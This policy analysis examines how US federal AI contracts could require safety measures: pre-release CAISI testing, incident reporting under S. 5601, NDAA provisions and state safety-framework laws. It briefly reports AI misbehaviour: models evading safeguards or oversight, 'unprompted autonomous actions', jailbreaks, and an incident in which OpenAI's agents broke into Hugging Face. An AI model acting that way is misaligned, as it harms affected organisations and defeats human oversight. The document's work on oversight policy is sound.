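Older proposals went further in some respects. The Institute for Law and AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* described a possible FAR clause that would prohibit contractors from publishing any sufficiently advanced model until reviewers had found it safe. This would in effect be a licensing requirement, though companies could avoid it by giving up federal money. The institute suggested narrowing that gap by also forbidding contractors to do business with companies that ignored the conditions, an approach it called "novel and aggressive". The paper surveyed what the law might allow and did not recommend the clause.

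CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, based its recommendations on federal cybersecurity rules for contractors. Suppliers' duties would increase with the risk of the system they sell, and only the riskier systems would need a compliance audit, because audits are expensive. Private auditors could help assess compliance, but the government would make the final decision. CSET also wanted contracting rules to require suppliers to report AI incidents where necessary. Its proposal would reach many more suppliers than ARI's. One argument for that wider reach is that the riskiest use of AI in government may not involve the most capable model.

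The Center for American Progress (2024) came close to this approach when it suggested that OMB adapt its rules on agency AI use for recipients of grants and loans, but the proposal would not have covered contractors.

| Proposal | Developers covered | Required action | Judge | Pass or take part | On failure | Needs Congress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | $100 million in training compute or $500 million in AI revenue | Pre-release evaluation | CAISI at least advises; final judge not named | Pass | No federal contracts | Not at first; ARI wants a statute |
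| Brundage and colleagues | Frontier developers selling to government | Outside audit; AI risk insurance | Accredited auditors | Take part; no pass mark | No purchase without an audit; effect of bad findings unspecified | Not specified |
| Tillipman | Developers in the June order's review | Testing against a public standard | CAISI sets the standard; accredited assessors test | Take part | Whatever agencies attach | For CAISI's funding and legal basis |
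| Federation of American Scientists | Developers who volunteer | Give research centers access | Centers test; NSA decides | Take part | No penalty; covered models go to the government and trusted partners first | No new law, but new money |
| Institute for Law and AI | Federal contractors with sufficiently advanced models | Review before publication | Government or outside experts | Pass | No publication | Probably not |
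| CSET | AI suppliers, by risk of the system | Meet risk standards; report incidents | Auditors assist; government decides | Pass, for riskier systems | Possible loss of eligibility | Not for contracting rules |

### Objections about suppliers and separate federal products

The main argument against such conditions is that some companies would leave the federal market rather than accept them. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, commented on GSA's March draft in *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. It predicted fewer suppliers, slower updates and higher prices, and warned that companies would have to build "federal-only product forks", separate versions of their products for the government. These cost money to maintain and tend to fall behind the commercial versions.

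The draft would have overridden a seller's commercial terms and made contractors responsible for the compliance of the AI companies whose services they used, according to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026). A reseller would therefore have been responsible for a developer it did not control. *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, warned that companies might have to choose between their commercial AI terms and their government contracts.

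The foundation supported its case with two precedents. FedRAMP moved away from federal-only products after years of delay. OMB required software suppliers to attest to secure development practices, then narrowed, postponed and finally rescinded the requirement.

These objections apply less strongly to safety testing than to the GSA draft. The draft regulated how a product behaved for government users, which makes a separate version necessary, whereas a test before release covers the model that everyone gets. Five large developers already give CAISI access voluntarily, so requiring them to take part would add little burden. Requiring them to pass is different, because failing could force a company to choose between a commercial launch and its federal contracts. If federal sales are a small part of its revenue, it might well choose the launch.

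Audit requirements could also reduce the number of suppliers, even though ARI's thresholds would protect small firms. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as anything that performs no more than a year behind the best, so a small company with a strong model would need an audit too. They also accept that there are too few qualified auditors and that some may refuse the riskiest work for fear of being sued.

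The Foundation for American Innovation supported a short set of terms that no agency could waive, including data protection and incident reporting, and would leave other requirements to individual orders. For testing, it preferred a voluntary period under existing law, which it set out in *Kicking the Tires* (2026), six days before ARI's letter.

Civil liberties groups worried instead that, under the March draft, the government could use its buying power to make AI less safe. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objected for this reason to the rule against refusals, which GSA later dropped. The Center for Democracy and Technology made a similar complaint, reported by MeriTalk, but also called for "commonsense guardrails" in federal contracts.

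## Bills and defense authorization acts that put AI duties into procurement

Safety conditions on federal contracts would be more durable in a statute than in any memorandum. Members of Congress have introduced several bills that would add AI duties to federal purchasing, but the duties that recently became law were part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual statute that sets policy for the Defense Department.

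The effect of an AI provision in a bill or defense authorization act depends on whether it requires action ("shall") or only permits it ("may"), and on who has to act. When Congress writes that the Secretary of Defense "shall" develop a policy, the department must develop it, but the policy reaches suppliers only through later regulations or contracts, as an OMB memorandum does.

| Measure | Who must do what | Status in early December 2026 |
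|---|---|---|
| Lieu bill, May 2026 | Agencies must use NIST's risk framework, including when they buy AI; national security systems are exempt | Referred to the House Science Committee |
| Fiscal 2026 defense act, section 1512 | The Defense Department must write an AI security policy and review its own practices | Law since December 2025 |
| Fiscal 2026 defense act, section 1533 | The Defense Department must set up a team and a framework for assessing AI models | Law since December 2025; framework due June 2027 |
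| House fiscal 2027 defense bill, AI incident program | The Defense Department must track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities | Passed the House in July; final text under negotiation |
| S. 5601 (Banks and Gillibrand), September 2026 | The Defense Department must issue regulations; large AI contractors must then report to it | Referred to the Senate Armed Services Committee |

### NIST's framework as a duty on agencies

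In May 2026 Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bill that would require federal agencies to use the AI Risk Management Framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, developed this voluntary guide in 2023. Its four functions are, roughly, to decide who is responsible for AI (govern), work out what could go wrong in a particular use (map), assess those risks (measure) and act on them (manage). According to FedScoop's *Federal agencies would use NIST’s AI guidelines under bipartisan House bill*, agencies would also have to work with NIST on further standards. Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, co-sponsored the bill.

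The bill would bind agencies and affect vendors only indirectly. Agencies would need information from developers to measure the risks of the models they buy, so vendors would probably face more questions and paperwork. But the framework sets no standard that a model must pass, so it would not stop an agency from buying a model that has not been tested for dangerous capabilities. M-25-21 has the same gap.

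The House's bipartisan AI task force, which Lieu co-led, had a similar reservation. Its 2024 report found that the framework "only sets the theoretical baseline" and is "not a standards document". The task force wanted NIST to add voluntary guidance, such as a version of the framework for particular federal systems. Lieu's bill would make the framework compulsory, although his own task force thought it too general to serve as a standard. Beyer called the framework "a natural starting point", which is a fair defense if NIST and the agencies write the more detailed standards.

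Lieu's bill has a large exemption for national security systems, which broadly include systems used for intelligence, military command and weapons, along with classified systems. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their most advanced AI on its classified networks, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. The bill would not cover those purchases.

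Senators Jerry Moran and Mark Warner had already introduced a Federal AI Risk Management Act in November 2023, and Lieu introduced a House version two months later. Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis followed in June 2024 with the PREPARED for AI Act, which covered purchasing in more detail. It would have required agencies to assess the risks of an AI use before buying a system for it, and to include terms on incident reporting and other matters in their AI contracts. All of these bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. If a reporting duty had been in statute, the next administration could not have dropped it by memorandum, as it did with OMB's 72-hour rule.

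### What the fiscal 2026 act requires of the Pentagon

President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI security within 180 days, or by mid-June 2026. The policy must address threats such as tampering with a model, extracting a copy of it, and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

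The policy must also include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems. These standards are meant to protect the systems from "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". Section 1512 does not require the tests of dangerous capabilities that advocates want.

The Secretary also had to review how well the department's own AI security practices work and report to the two Armed Services committees by 31 August 2026. Among other things, the report must cover the risks of unauthorised AI software, gaps in existing security, and any new authority or legislation the department needs. That last item could matter to suppliers because the Pentagon could use it to ask Congress for power to demand more from AI developers.

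Section 1533 deals with purchasing more directly. It required the Secretary to set up a cross-department team by June 2026 to oversee the assessment of AI models. The team must complete an assessment framework by June 2027, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*. The framework will apply to models the department buys as well as those it develops. It must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with the department's ethical principles for AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

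Congress let the team decide what the testing procedures will cover. If they cover dangerous capabilities, contracting officers could make the procedures a condition of eligibility for Pentagon contracts. If they cover only whether models perform military tasks reliably, the framework would do little for frontier safety. WilmerHale points out that a Biden-era framework for AI in national security listed prohibited and high-risk uses, and that Congress did not ask the Pentagon for a similar list.

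It is not publicly clear whether the department met the June deadlines for the policy and the team, or the August deadline for the report. The report goes to the committees, and section 1512 doesn't require its publication, so the lack of a public copy is weak evidence that it is late.

The act also affects how intelligence agencies use publicly available models in classified settings. Section 6603 calls for policies that include standards for testing a model's safety, fairness and trustworthiness, among other things. It states that nothing in the section authorises an intelligence official to direct a vendor to alter a model "to favor a particular viewpoint". Section 6602 calls for template contract terms for AI, but WilmerHale notes that agencies do not have to use them.

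Congress was much more direct about foreign AI. Section 1532 prohibits the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and High Flyer, or from companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Contractors may not use these systems either. The Secretary may grant waivers case by case, for example for research or counterterrorism. Congress could write this eligibility condition into statute without a team or a framework because it could name the suppliers it wanted to exclude. A safety condition is harder to write, since someone has to design a test and judge the results. Congress gave that work to the department in section 1533, and did the same in section 1513 for security requirements on the AI the department buys.

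### AI provisions in the fiscal 2027 bills

The House passed its fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill on 22 July 2026 by 219 votes to 206, MeriTalk reported. The bill would establish a program to identify, track, analyze and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department, at every stage from development and testing to procurement and operation.

MeriTalk describes the program as a requirement on the department, so suppliers would have to report to the program only if officials added a reporting clause to their contracts. Without that clause, the department would probably learn about failures that military users notice, but not about those inside a developer's systems, such as stolen model weights or a model that evaded its safeguards during testing.

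Other provisions would affect contract terms more directly. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compares the House and Senate bills. Section 1637 of the Senate bill would change the Pentagon's DFARS to protect government data from unauthorised disclosure and keep it from being used to train commercial models, much like the data terms in GSA's clause. Section 803 of the House bill would limit which FAR and DFARS clauses apply to commercial products. This could make safety conditions harder to impose, because companies sell most frontier models as commercial products.

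### Reporting duties for the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers

The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026 is the measure closest to what advocates have proposed. Senators Jim Banks (R-Indiana) and Kirsten Gillibrand (D-New York) introduced it as S. 5601 on 29 September, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The bill would give the Secretary of Defense 180 days from enactment to issue regulations requiring large AI contractors to report on their security and their models.

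Vincent's account and The Vanguard USA's describe these mandatory duties for contractors:

- With any bid, and afterwards at least every 90 days, they would certify information about their security. It would include how they vet staff, who has access to model weights, and how they prevent theft and tampering.
- Within 72 hours of discovery, they would report incidents that pose an acute national security risk, such as theft of model weights.
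- Within seven days of finding that a problem is material, they would report vulnerabilities in a model or worrying behavior by it.

The information contractors must submit would include past evasions of safeguards, "unprompted autonomous actions" and other concerning behavior by their models. This goes well beyond the insider threats in the bill's title. No other measure in this group would require a company to tell the government about unintended behavior by its models.

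The Secretary would also have to inform the Armed Services committees within seven days of receiving a 72-hour report, and the department would have to send Congress a broader report within a year.

The bill sets no minimum security standard, and its guidance on reducing insider threats is voluntary. A contractor would have to disclose how it vets staff but would not have to vet them any better, so a company with poor security could comply by describing it accurately every 90 days. Contracting officials would still learn about the weakness before making an award, and could decide whether to choose another supplier or negotiate stricter terms.

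A contractor must meet two conditions to be covered. It must have, or be seeking, Pentagon contracts worth at least $100 million in total for AI systems or services that use them. It must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous three years, counting affiliates, or use a model from a company that did.

These tests cover fewer developers than the thresholds from Americans for Responsible Innovation, because they depend on sales to a single department. In 2025 the Pentagon gave four frontier developers contracts worth up to $200 million each. A developer whose actual contracts came to $60 million would be exempt, however capable its models were. Anthropic, which the Pentagon left out of the May agreements, would be exempt unless it held or sought enough Pentagon business.

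The second test also covers companies that build products on someone else's model. A contractor with a $150 million contract for software that runs on Claude could have to report even if Anthropic did not have to. The contractor might know little about how Anthropic vets its staff or stores its weights, so the quality of its reports would depend on what Anthropic agreed to tell it.

The 180-day deadline for the regulations may be optimistic. Field reports that the House wants a special team to clear a backlog of DFARS cases, with regular briefings until the backlog falls below 180 days.

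Banks has also tried to get some of this information without legislation. On 7 October he wrote to the Defense Secretary and the OMB director, urging the Pentagon to ask developers about their counterintelligence measures and controls on employee access (IANS, *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*). Companies could refuse such a request, whereas under the bill a large contractor that refused would be in breach of federal regulations.

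### Why these measures travel in the defense act

Most standalone bills never reach a floor vote, but Congress passes a defense authorization act every year. The fiscal 2026 act was the 65th in a row and passed the House 312 to 112 and the Senate 77 to 20, according to Holland & Knight (2025). The Progressive Policy Institute's *The Good the Bad and the Ugly in the NDAA* (2025) describes the act as one of the few regular bills that can still get through Congress and says this is why it collects amendments unrelated to defense. A provision in the act does not need its own floor time or majority. Members were voting on more than 3,000 pages, and very few would have rejected the whole act over section 1533.

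A bill's chances also depend on its committee. The Senate Armed Services Committee has S. 5601, and its leaders help negotiate the final defense act, so they could add the bill's text to it. Lieu's bill went to the House Science Committee, which has no comparable annual bill. The American AI Security Act, which would regulate developers directly, went to two House committees (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). The FRONTIER Act, which would also regulate developers directly, may lose its Republican co-author as its Democratic sponsor rewrites it, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

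Defense acts can also carry civilian policy. NIST wrote its risk framework because of the National AI Initiative Act, which became law as part of the fiscal 2021 defense act after Congress overrode President Trump's veto.

Using the defense authorization act has two drawbacks for sponsors. First, a provision that the Armed Services committees write usually binds only the Defense Department, not civilian agencies. Lieu's bill, which has nearly the opposite coverage, has stalled. Second, opponents can get provisions removed in the final negotiations. In 2025 negotiators left out a moratorium on state AI laws, which lacked support in both parties, and a rule giving US customers priority for advanced chips, which the White House reportedly opposed. Conditions on companies are natural targets. In October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense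 Authorization Act* (2026) urged the committees to drop a Senate limit on stock buybacks by Pentagon contractors, arguing that it could drive companies out of the defense market. AI developers could make the same argument against a requirement to report every 90 days. Duties on the department itself attract less opposition of this kind, which may be why most of the AI provisions that survive take that form.

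The defense act can also be delayed. On 14 July a Senate vote to start debate on the fiscal 2027 version failed, 50 to 46, because Democrats objected to the war with Iran and to the level of spending. Staff from the two chambers began reconciling their bills in September anyway. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, which gave them less reason to settle before January. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still called enactment likely, but only after negotiators removed or changed partisan House provisions.

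By early December the bill had not become law. *Shutdown talks pick up as Democrats press to limit military action* (The Business Times) reported that on 2 December lawmakers were still discussing whether to put it into the stopgap funding bill needed before 11 December. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill* (Richman, 2026) reported that Senate Majority Leader John Thune took the first procedural step the next day on a package that might include it. Negotiators had not released the text, so outsiders could not tell whether it still contained the AI incident program or now included S. 5601. Any of these measures that Congress does not pass before the new Congress begins in January will expire and need to be reintroduced.

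## Access for government testing before release as a condition

Neither the AI duties Congress has enacted nor GSA's contract terms require developers to let the government test a model before release. Five large developers already give CAISI this access voluntarily, so a requirement would build on current practice. But a contract term would have to settle details that companies and officials can now work out case by case.

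The contract term has to identify the exact model version and specify whether testers get it with its safeguards on or off. It also has to define release. A developer may give a model first to its own staff, then to a few chosen partners and later to the public, so "30 days before release" could refer to three different dates. Anthropic, for example, announced in April that it would give Mythos to selected partners first, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. A workable clause might read: "At least 30 days before any outside customer can use a covered model, the developer shall give CAISI access to that version, with and without its safeguards."

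### Access, completion and passing

A drafter also has to decide what counts as compliance. An access condition requires the developer to hand over the model on time. A completion condition also requires the testers to finish, whatever they find. A pass condition requires them to judge the model safe enough as well, as in the "greenlight" that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed.

| | Access condition | Completion condition | Pass condition |
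|---|---|---|---|
| The test is slow | Agencies can buy a model that nobody has finished testing | The developer loses federal sales and agencies wait | The developer loses federal sales and agencies wait |
| The test wrongly finds a danger | The developer stays eligible | The developer stays eligible | The developer loses contracts |
| The test misses a danger | Agencies and the public are exposed | Agencies and the public are exposed | Agencies and the public are exposed, and agencies may trust the model more because it passed |

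Suppose a developer gives CAISI a model 30 days before release, but testing takes ten weeks. If the condition requires only access, agencies can buy the model at release, and anyone harmed by an undiscovered flaw bears the risk. If it requires completed testing, federal sales start nearly six weeks late. The public still gets the model on schedule, so requiring completion does little for anyone but federal users unless the developer values federal revenue enough to delay the whole launch.

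Requiring models to pass a test also means setting a standard. Someone has to decide, for example, how much help with a cyberattack is too much, and defend that decision when a company loses a contract over it. An access condition needs no such judgment, so it is much easier to write and enforce. However, a developer could comply fully and then sell agencies a model that CAISI had found dangerous. To avoid this, an agency could require the developer to share the results with the contracting officer, who could weigh them like any other evidence about the product.

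### What CAISI does now

CAISI's agreements with AI developers give it access to their models. The three signed in May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and joint research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the current administration's policies. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

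Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

CAISI is also linked to federal purchasing through its March 2026 agreement to support evaluations for GSA's USAi platform. An agency choosing a model there could in principle use CAISI's findings instead of running its own tests. The agreement doesn't require testing for companies to sell to agencies, but CAISI would be an obvious source of evidence if GSA ever adds that requirement.

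### Money, staff and legal footing

CAISI is small for this work. Congress gives it $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report that ABC News published in November 2026. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July article in Transformer, puts this year's funding at about $15 million, which includes part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. The British institute has more than three times the staff. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's testing, since CAISI may report problems privately, but it suggests that CAISI has less influence on the finished product.

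CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April the administration removed its new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. The administration recently renamed the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A clause that names CAISI as the tester should add "or its successor".

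No statute sets out CAISI's duties, and neither the government nor the companies are legally required to act on its findings. Transformer reports that CAISI's results had little influence when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, a decision that senior officials and business leaders were fighting over. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline. The government therefore already has ways to hold back a model, and has used them without relying on its own testers. If contracts required models to pass government tests, the same people might well decide which models pass.

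Two proposals would give CAISI a firmer basis. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee marked up in late June, would write CAISI's current work into law and authorise $20 million, the most that House rules allowed the committee to include. It would also order a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million, move CAISI elsewhere in the Commerce Department and have it license private auditors. Frontier developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Neither proposal appears to have become law.

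A statute would matter for contracts even if it gave CAISI no power over developers. A company that needs a test result to sell to the government also needs the testing office to stay open and adequately staffed for the length of the contract. The current administration could close CAISI without asking Congress, which would leave suppliers without the office that runs the tests their contracts require.

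### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which set up a second route for testing. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design it. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, had only a consulting role.

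The classified benchmark that the NSA director uses to designate covered models measures only "advanced cyber capabilities". The order does not mention biological or chemical weapons in this process, so a model that was excellent at biology but poor at hacking could fall below the threshold. CAISI's agreements cover national security risks generally. An agency that required access only for covered models would adopt the narrower scope, perhaps unintentionally.

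Developers can then volunteer covered models for government access for "up to 30 days" before they release them to "other trusted partners". Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could offer three and still comply with the order. The period also ends when the first outside partners get the model, which may be weeks before the public does. The draft set the maximum at 90 days. Tillipman recounts that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony at a few hours' notice after objections from David Sacks, its former AI adviser, and other technology figures. The President signed the 30-day version twelve days later.

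The order states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This wording gives officials no new power but does not take away powers they already have, and a later section preserves agencies' authority under other laws. An agency that made access a condition of purchase would therefore have to rely on purchasing law, rather than the order, for its authority.

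Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that developers can't decline the designation even if they decline to hand over their models (Breaking Defense, 2026). The NSA can assess a model whether or not its developer takes part. The designation carries no legal penalty, but it could still affect sales if buyers learned of it.

### What followed the August deadline

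The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and that the framework itself is unclassified but withheld. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

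Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who attended a White House briefing on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two criteria. Because it excludes open models, a developer could release a very capable open-weight model without review under the framework. Officials from several offices would review submitted models, and the government would keep the models in high-security environments and log who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

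When testing happens close to release, the tested model will closely resemble the one customers get, but there is less time to fix problems. Testing at that stage also does nothing about harm that a model causes during development, such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the incident exposed a gap in the framework. Companies at the August briefing could not scan or photograph the document, so they have had to rely on memory. They still did not know exactly how to submit a model or who would review it.

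No agency appears to have tied its contracts to the framework, and GSA's September clause does not do so. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, does not tie contracts to it either. The accord calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, creates no new regulatory requirements.

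A contracting officer who wanted a testing condition today would do better to require a CAISI agreement than participation in the framework. Bidders know the agreements exist and roughly what they involve, but many have never seen the framework and could not tell whether they met its terms.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic would accept

The plans that OpenAI and Anthropic published in June differ mainly in who would bear the consequences of delay and error. OpenAI's plan would make evaluation mandatory but would not let the government block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. Anthropic's plan would let the government block a deployment or reverse one that had already happened.

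OpenAI's plan resembles a completion condition with a time limit. The limit protects developers from delays caused by an understaffed tester, a reasonable concern given CAISI's budget. But the tests would lapse if the government didn't staff them properly, and an administration that disliked testing could end it in practice by underfunding the evaluators. Even a completed test with alarming results would not stop the release, though it might embarrass the developer into waiting.

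Anthropic's plan comes closer to requiring that models pass a test, and the power to reverse a deployment could also be used against dangers that the first test missed. A false alarm would hurt the developer much more, because it could lose every customer at once. The plan depends heavily on companies being able to trust the testers, and the handling of Mythos and Fable does not inspire much confidence.

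Purchasing rules could reproduce parts of each plan. An agency could copy OpenAI's time limit by treating a developer as compliant once the deadline passes, if the developer gave testers access on time and answered their questions. The nearest equivalent to the power of reversal in Anthropic's plan is the government's right under the GSA clause to suspend its own use of a model, which would not affect other customers.

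### How many tests, and how many teams

Whether it is practical to require models to complete or pass government testing before release depends on how many tests the government can run. The figures here are illustrative assumptions. Five developers each release four major models a year. A full test takes one team four weeks, including the write-up, so a team working 48 weeks a year can finish 12 tests. Each team has nine people to cover cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, and each person costs $300,000 a year, including overheads.

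| Case | Tests a year | Teams needed | Staff cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major releases from five developers | 20 | 2 | $5.4 million |
| The same, but a quarter of models fail and need a second test | 25 | 3 | $8.1 million |
| Major releases from ten developers | 40 | 4 | $10.8 million |
| Monthly updates from five developers | 60 | 5 | $13.5 million |

CAISI could just about afford the first case from its $10 million appropriation, before paying for computing power or its other duties. That case is plausible because CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations since the first agreements in 2024, or somewhat over 20 a year, although some were probably much shorter than four weeks. But the Federation of American Scientists estimates $30–75 million for 15–30 evaluations, which is at least $1 million each, some of it presumably for setting up. Twenty evaluations at that price would cost twice CAISI's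 appropriation.

Average capacity also doesn't account for timing, and developers often release models close together to compete with one another. If all five submitted a model in the same week, two teams would finish two tests by week four, two more by week eight and the last by week twelve. Under an access condition with a 30-day window, three of the five models would go on sale before their tests were complete. Under a completion condition, the last developer in the queue would wait about eight weeks longer than the first two to sell to the government. The government would then need a fair way to order the queue, since the order could decide who wins a contract. Extra teams would shorten the queue but would have little to do in quiet months.

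### Frequent updates

Testing every update in full would take five teams in the example, but many updates are minor. Requiring the full four weeks only for major releases, and a one-week check for the other 40 updates, would take 120 team-weeks a year, which three teams could handle. Deciding which updates are major is difficult. If the developer decides, it has a reason to call a large improvement minor, so CAISI should be able to pick some minor updates for full testing without warning.

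The GSA clause already gives agencies 30 days' written notice before a contractor adds or replaces a model. A testing clause could use the same period, with CAISI receiving the new version on the day the agency gets the notice. If the test ran late, the agency could keep using the old version as long as the developer kept it available.

### Capability added after the test

A model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights. Suppose CAISI tests a model in January and finds that it can't carry out a long cyberattack by itself. In April the developer connects it to software that lets it run code, remember earlier steps and divide work among many copies. A clause covering "each new version of the model" would not require another test, because its weights are the same.

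Testing without safeguards does not solve this, because the tests would still lack a tool that did not exist in January. CAISI could test the model with the best tools it can build, but its few staff would be competing with the developer's engineers and every customer who builds on the model. A better clause would also treat a major new tool as a release. CAISI's agreements already allow assessment after deployment, so the contract would mainly have to require the developer to report the new tool and keep access open. The clause would not cover tools that customers build, and regular retesting is probably the only way to catch those.

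### A tester in dispute with the developer

The Pentagon was in court against Anthropic, and the NSA, which is part of the same department, would have the power to designate the company's models. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum issued within days of the June order, also directs defense and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its AI policies. CAISI is in a separate department, but that separation gives developers less protection than it once did. Two former officials told the Associated Press that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

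An access condition limits the damage that a hostile tester can do, because the company keeps its eligibility whatever the test result. Officials could still refuse to accept the model, or claim that the access was inadequate, and then exclude the company for not complying. A clause should therefore count a documented offer of access as compliance if CAISI does not take it up within a set time. Under a pass condition, the developer would also need a right to see the findings and to appeal to someone outside the dispute, neither of which the June order provides.

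### A standard that bidders cannot see

Tillipman would keep the test questions secret but publish the standard, and purchasing rules are a further reason to publish it. A solicitation that required a model to "satisfy the classified benchmark" would disclose the evaluation factor, as the rules require, without telling bidders how to meet it. A losing company could challenge how the agency applied the requirement, but it might never learn why it got its result.

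An unpublished framework also favors companies that officials chose to brief. Firms outside the August meeting faced a complicated choice about whether to take part, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' warnings that the secrecy could decide who gets a head start. If participation became a condition of eligibility, a small laboratory could lose a federal contract for not following rules it could not read. An access condition that names a public CAISI procedure and a public size threshold would avoid this, even if every test question stayed secret.

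## A published safety framework and incident reporting as conditions

A test before release shows what one model can do when it is tested. A safety framework also covers models that a developer never sells to an agency, and incident reports cover failures that the tests missed. Agencies could require both without running any tests themselves.

The simplest condition would require the developer to have published a safety framework, but it would exclude almost nobody. California already requires large developers to publish one, New York will from 1 January 2027, and Illinois will from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national compliance standard, since developers will offer the same models in those states and nationwide. A federal condition is therefore worth adding only if it demands more than these laws or increases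 the penalty for a breach.

### Publishing, including and following

A requirement to have a safety framework can refer to three duties. A duty to publish requires the developer to post a document, whatever it contains. A duty to include requires the document to cover listed topics. A duty to follow makes the developer liable for departing from what it published.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) imposes all three on "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed the same revenue threshold but counted only revenue from AI.

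California's rules on what a framework must include are weak. A framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, but the law sets no minimum for any of them. A company that seldom uses outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so. New York's wording is a little stricter. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the January bill to rewrite the state's RAISE Act, would require developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A regulator could use the words "in detail" to reject a one-line answer, but not a detailed description of minimal safety practices.

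The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists the same ten topics, including following national and international standards and responding to incidents. The table covers the other eight, with separate rows for capability thresholds and the evaluations that detect them, and suggests what a contract would have to add before an agency could check compliance.

| Element | What all three states require the framework to describe | What a contract could add |
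|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | How the developer defines levels that could pose a catastrophic risk | Levels that an outside evaluator could recognise |
| Evaluations | How it assesses whether a model has reached a level | Which tests it runs, how often and on which version |
| Safeguards by level | How it applies safeguards after those assessments | The safeguards for each level, named in advance |
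| Release decisions | How it reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it widely inside the company | A written record of each decision and the reasons for it |
| Security | How it protects unreleased model weights | A minimum standard of protection |
| Internal deployment | How it manages risks from its own use of its models, including models that evade oversight | The same checks before wide internal use as before release |
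| Governance | How it makes sure that staff carry out the framework | A named executive who can stop a release |
| Outside review | How it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards | A copy of the findings for the agency |
| Amendment | What triggers an update | Notice before a change takes effect |

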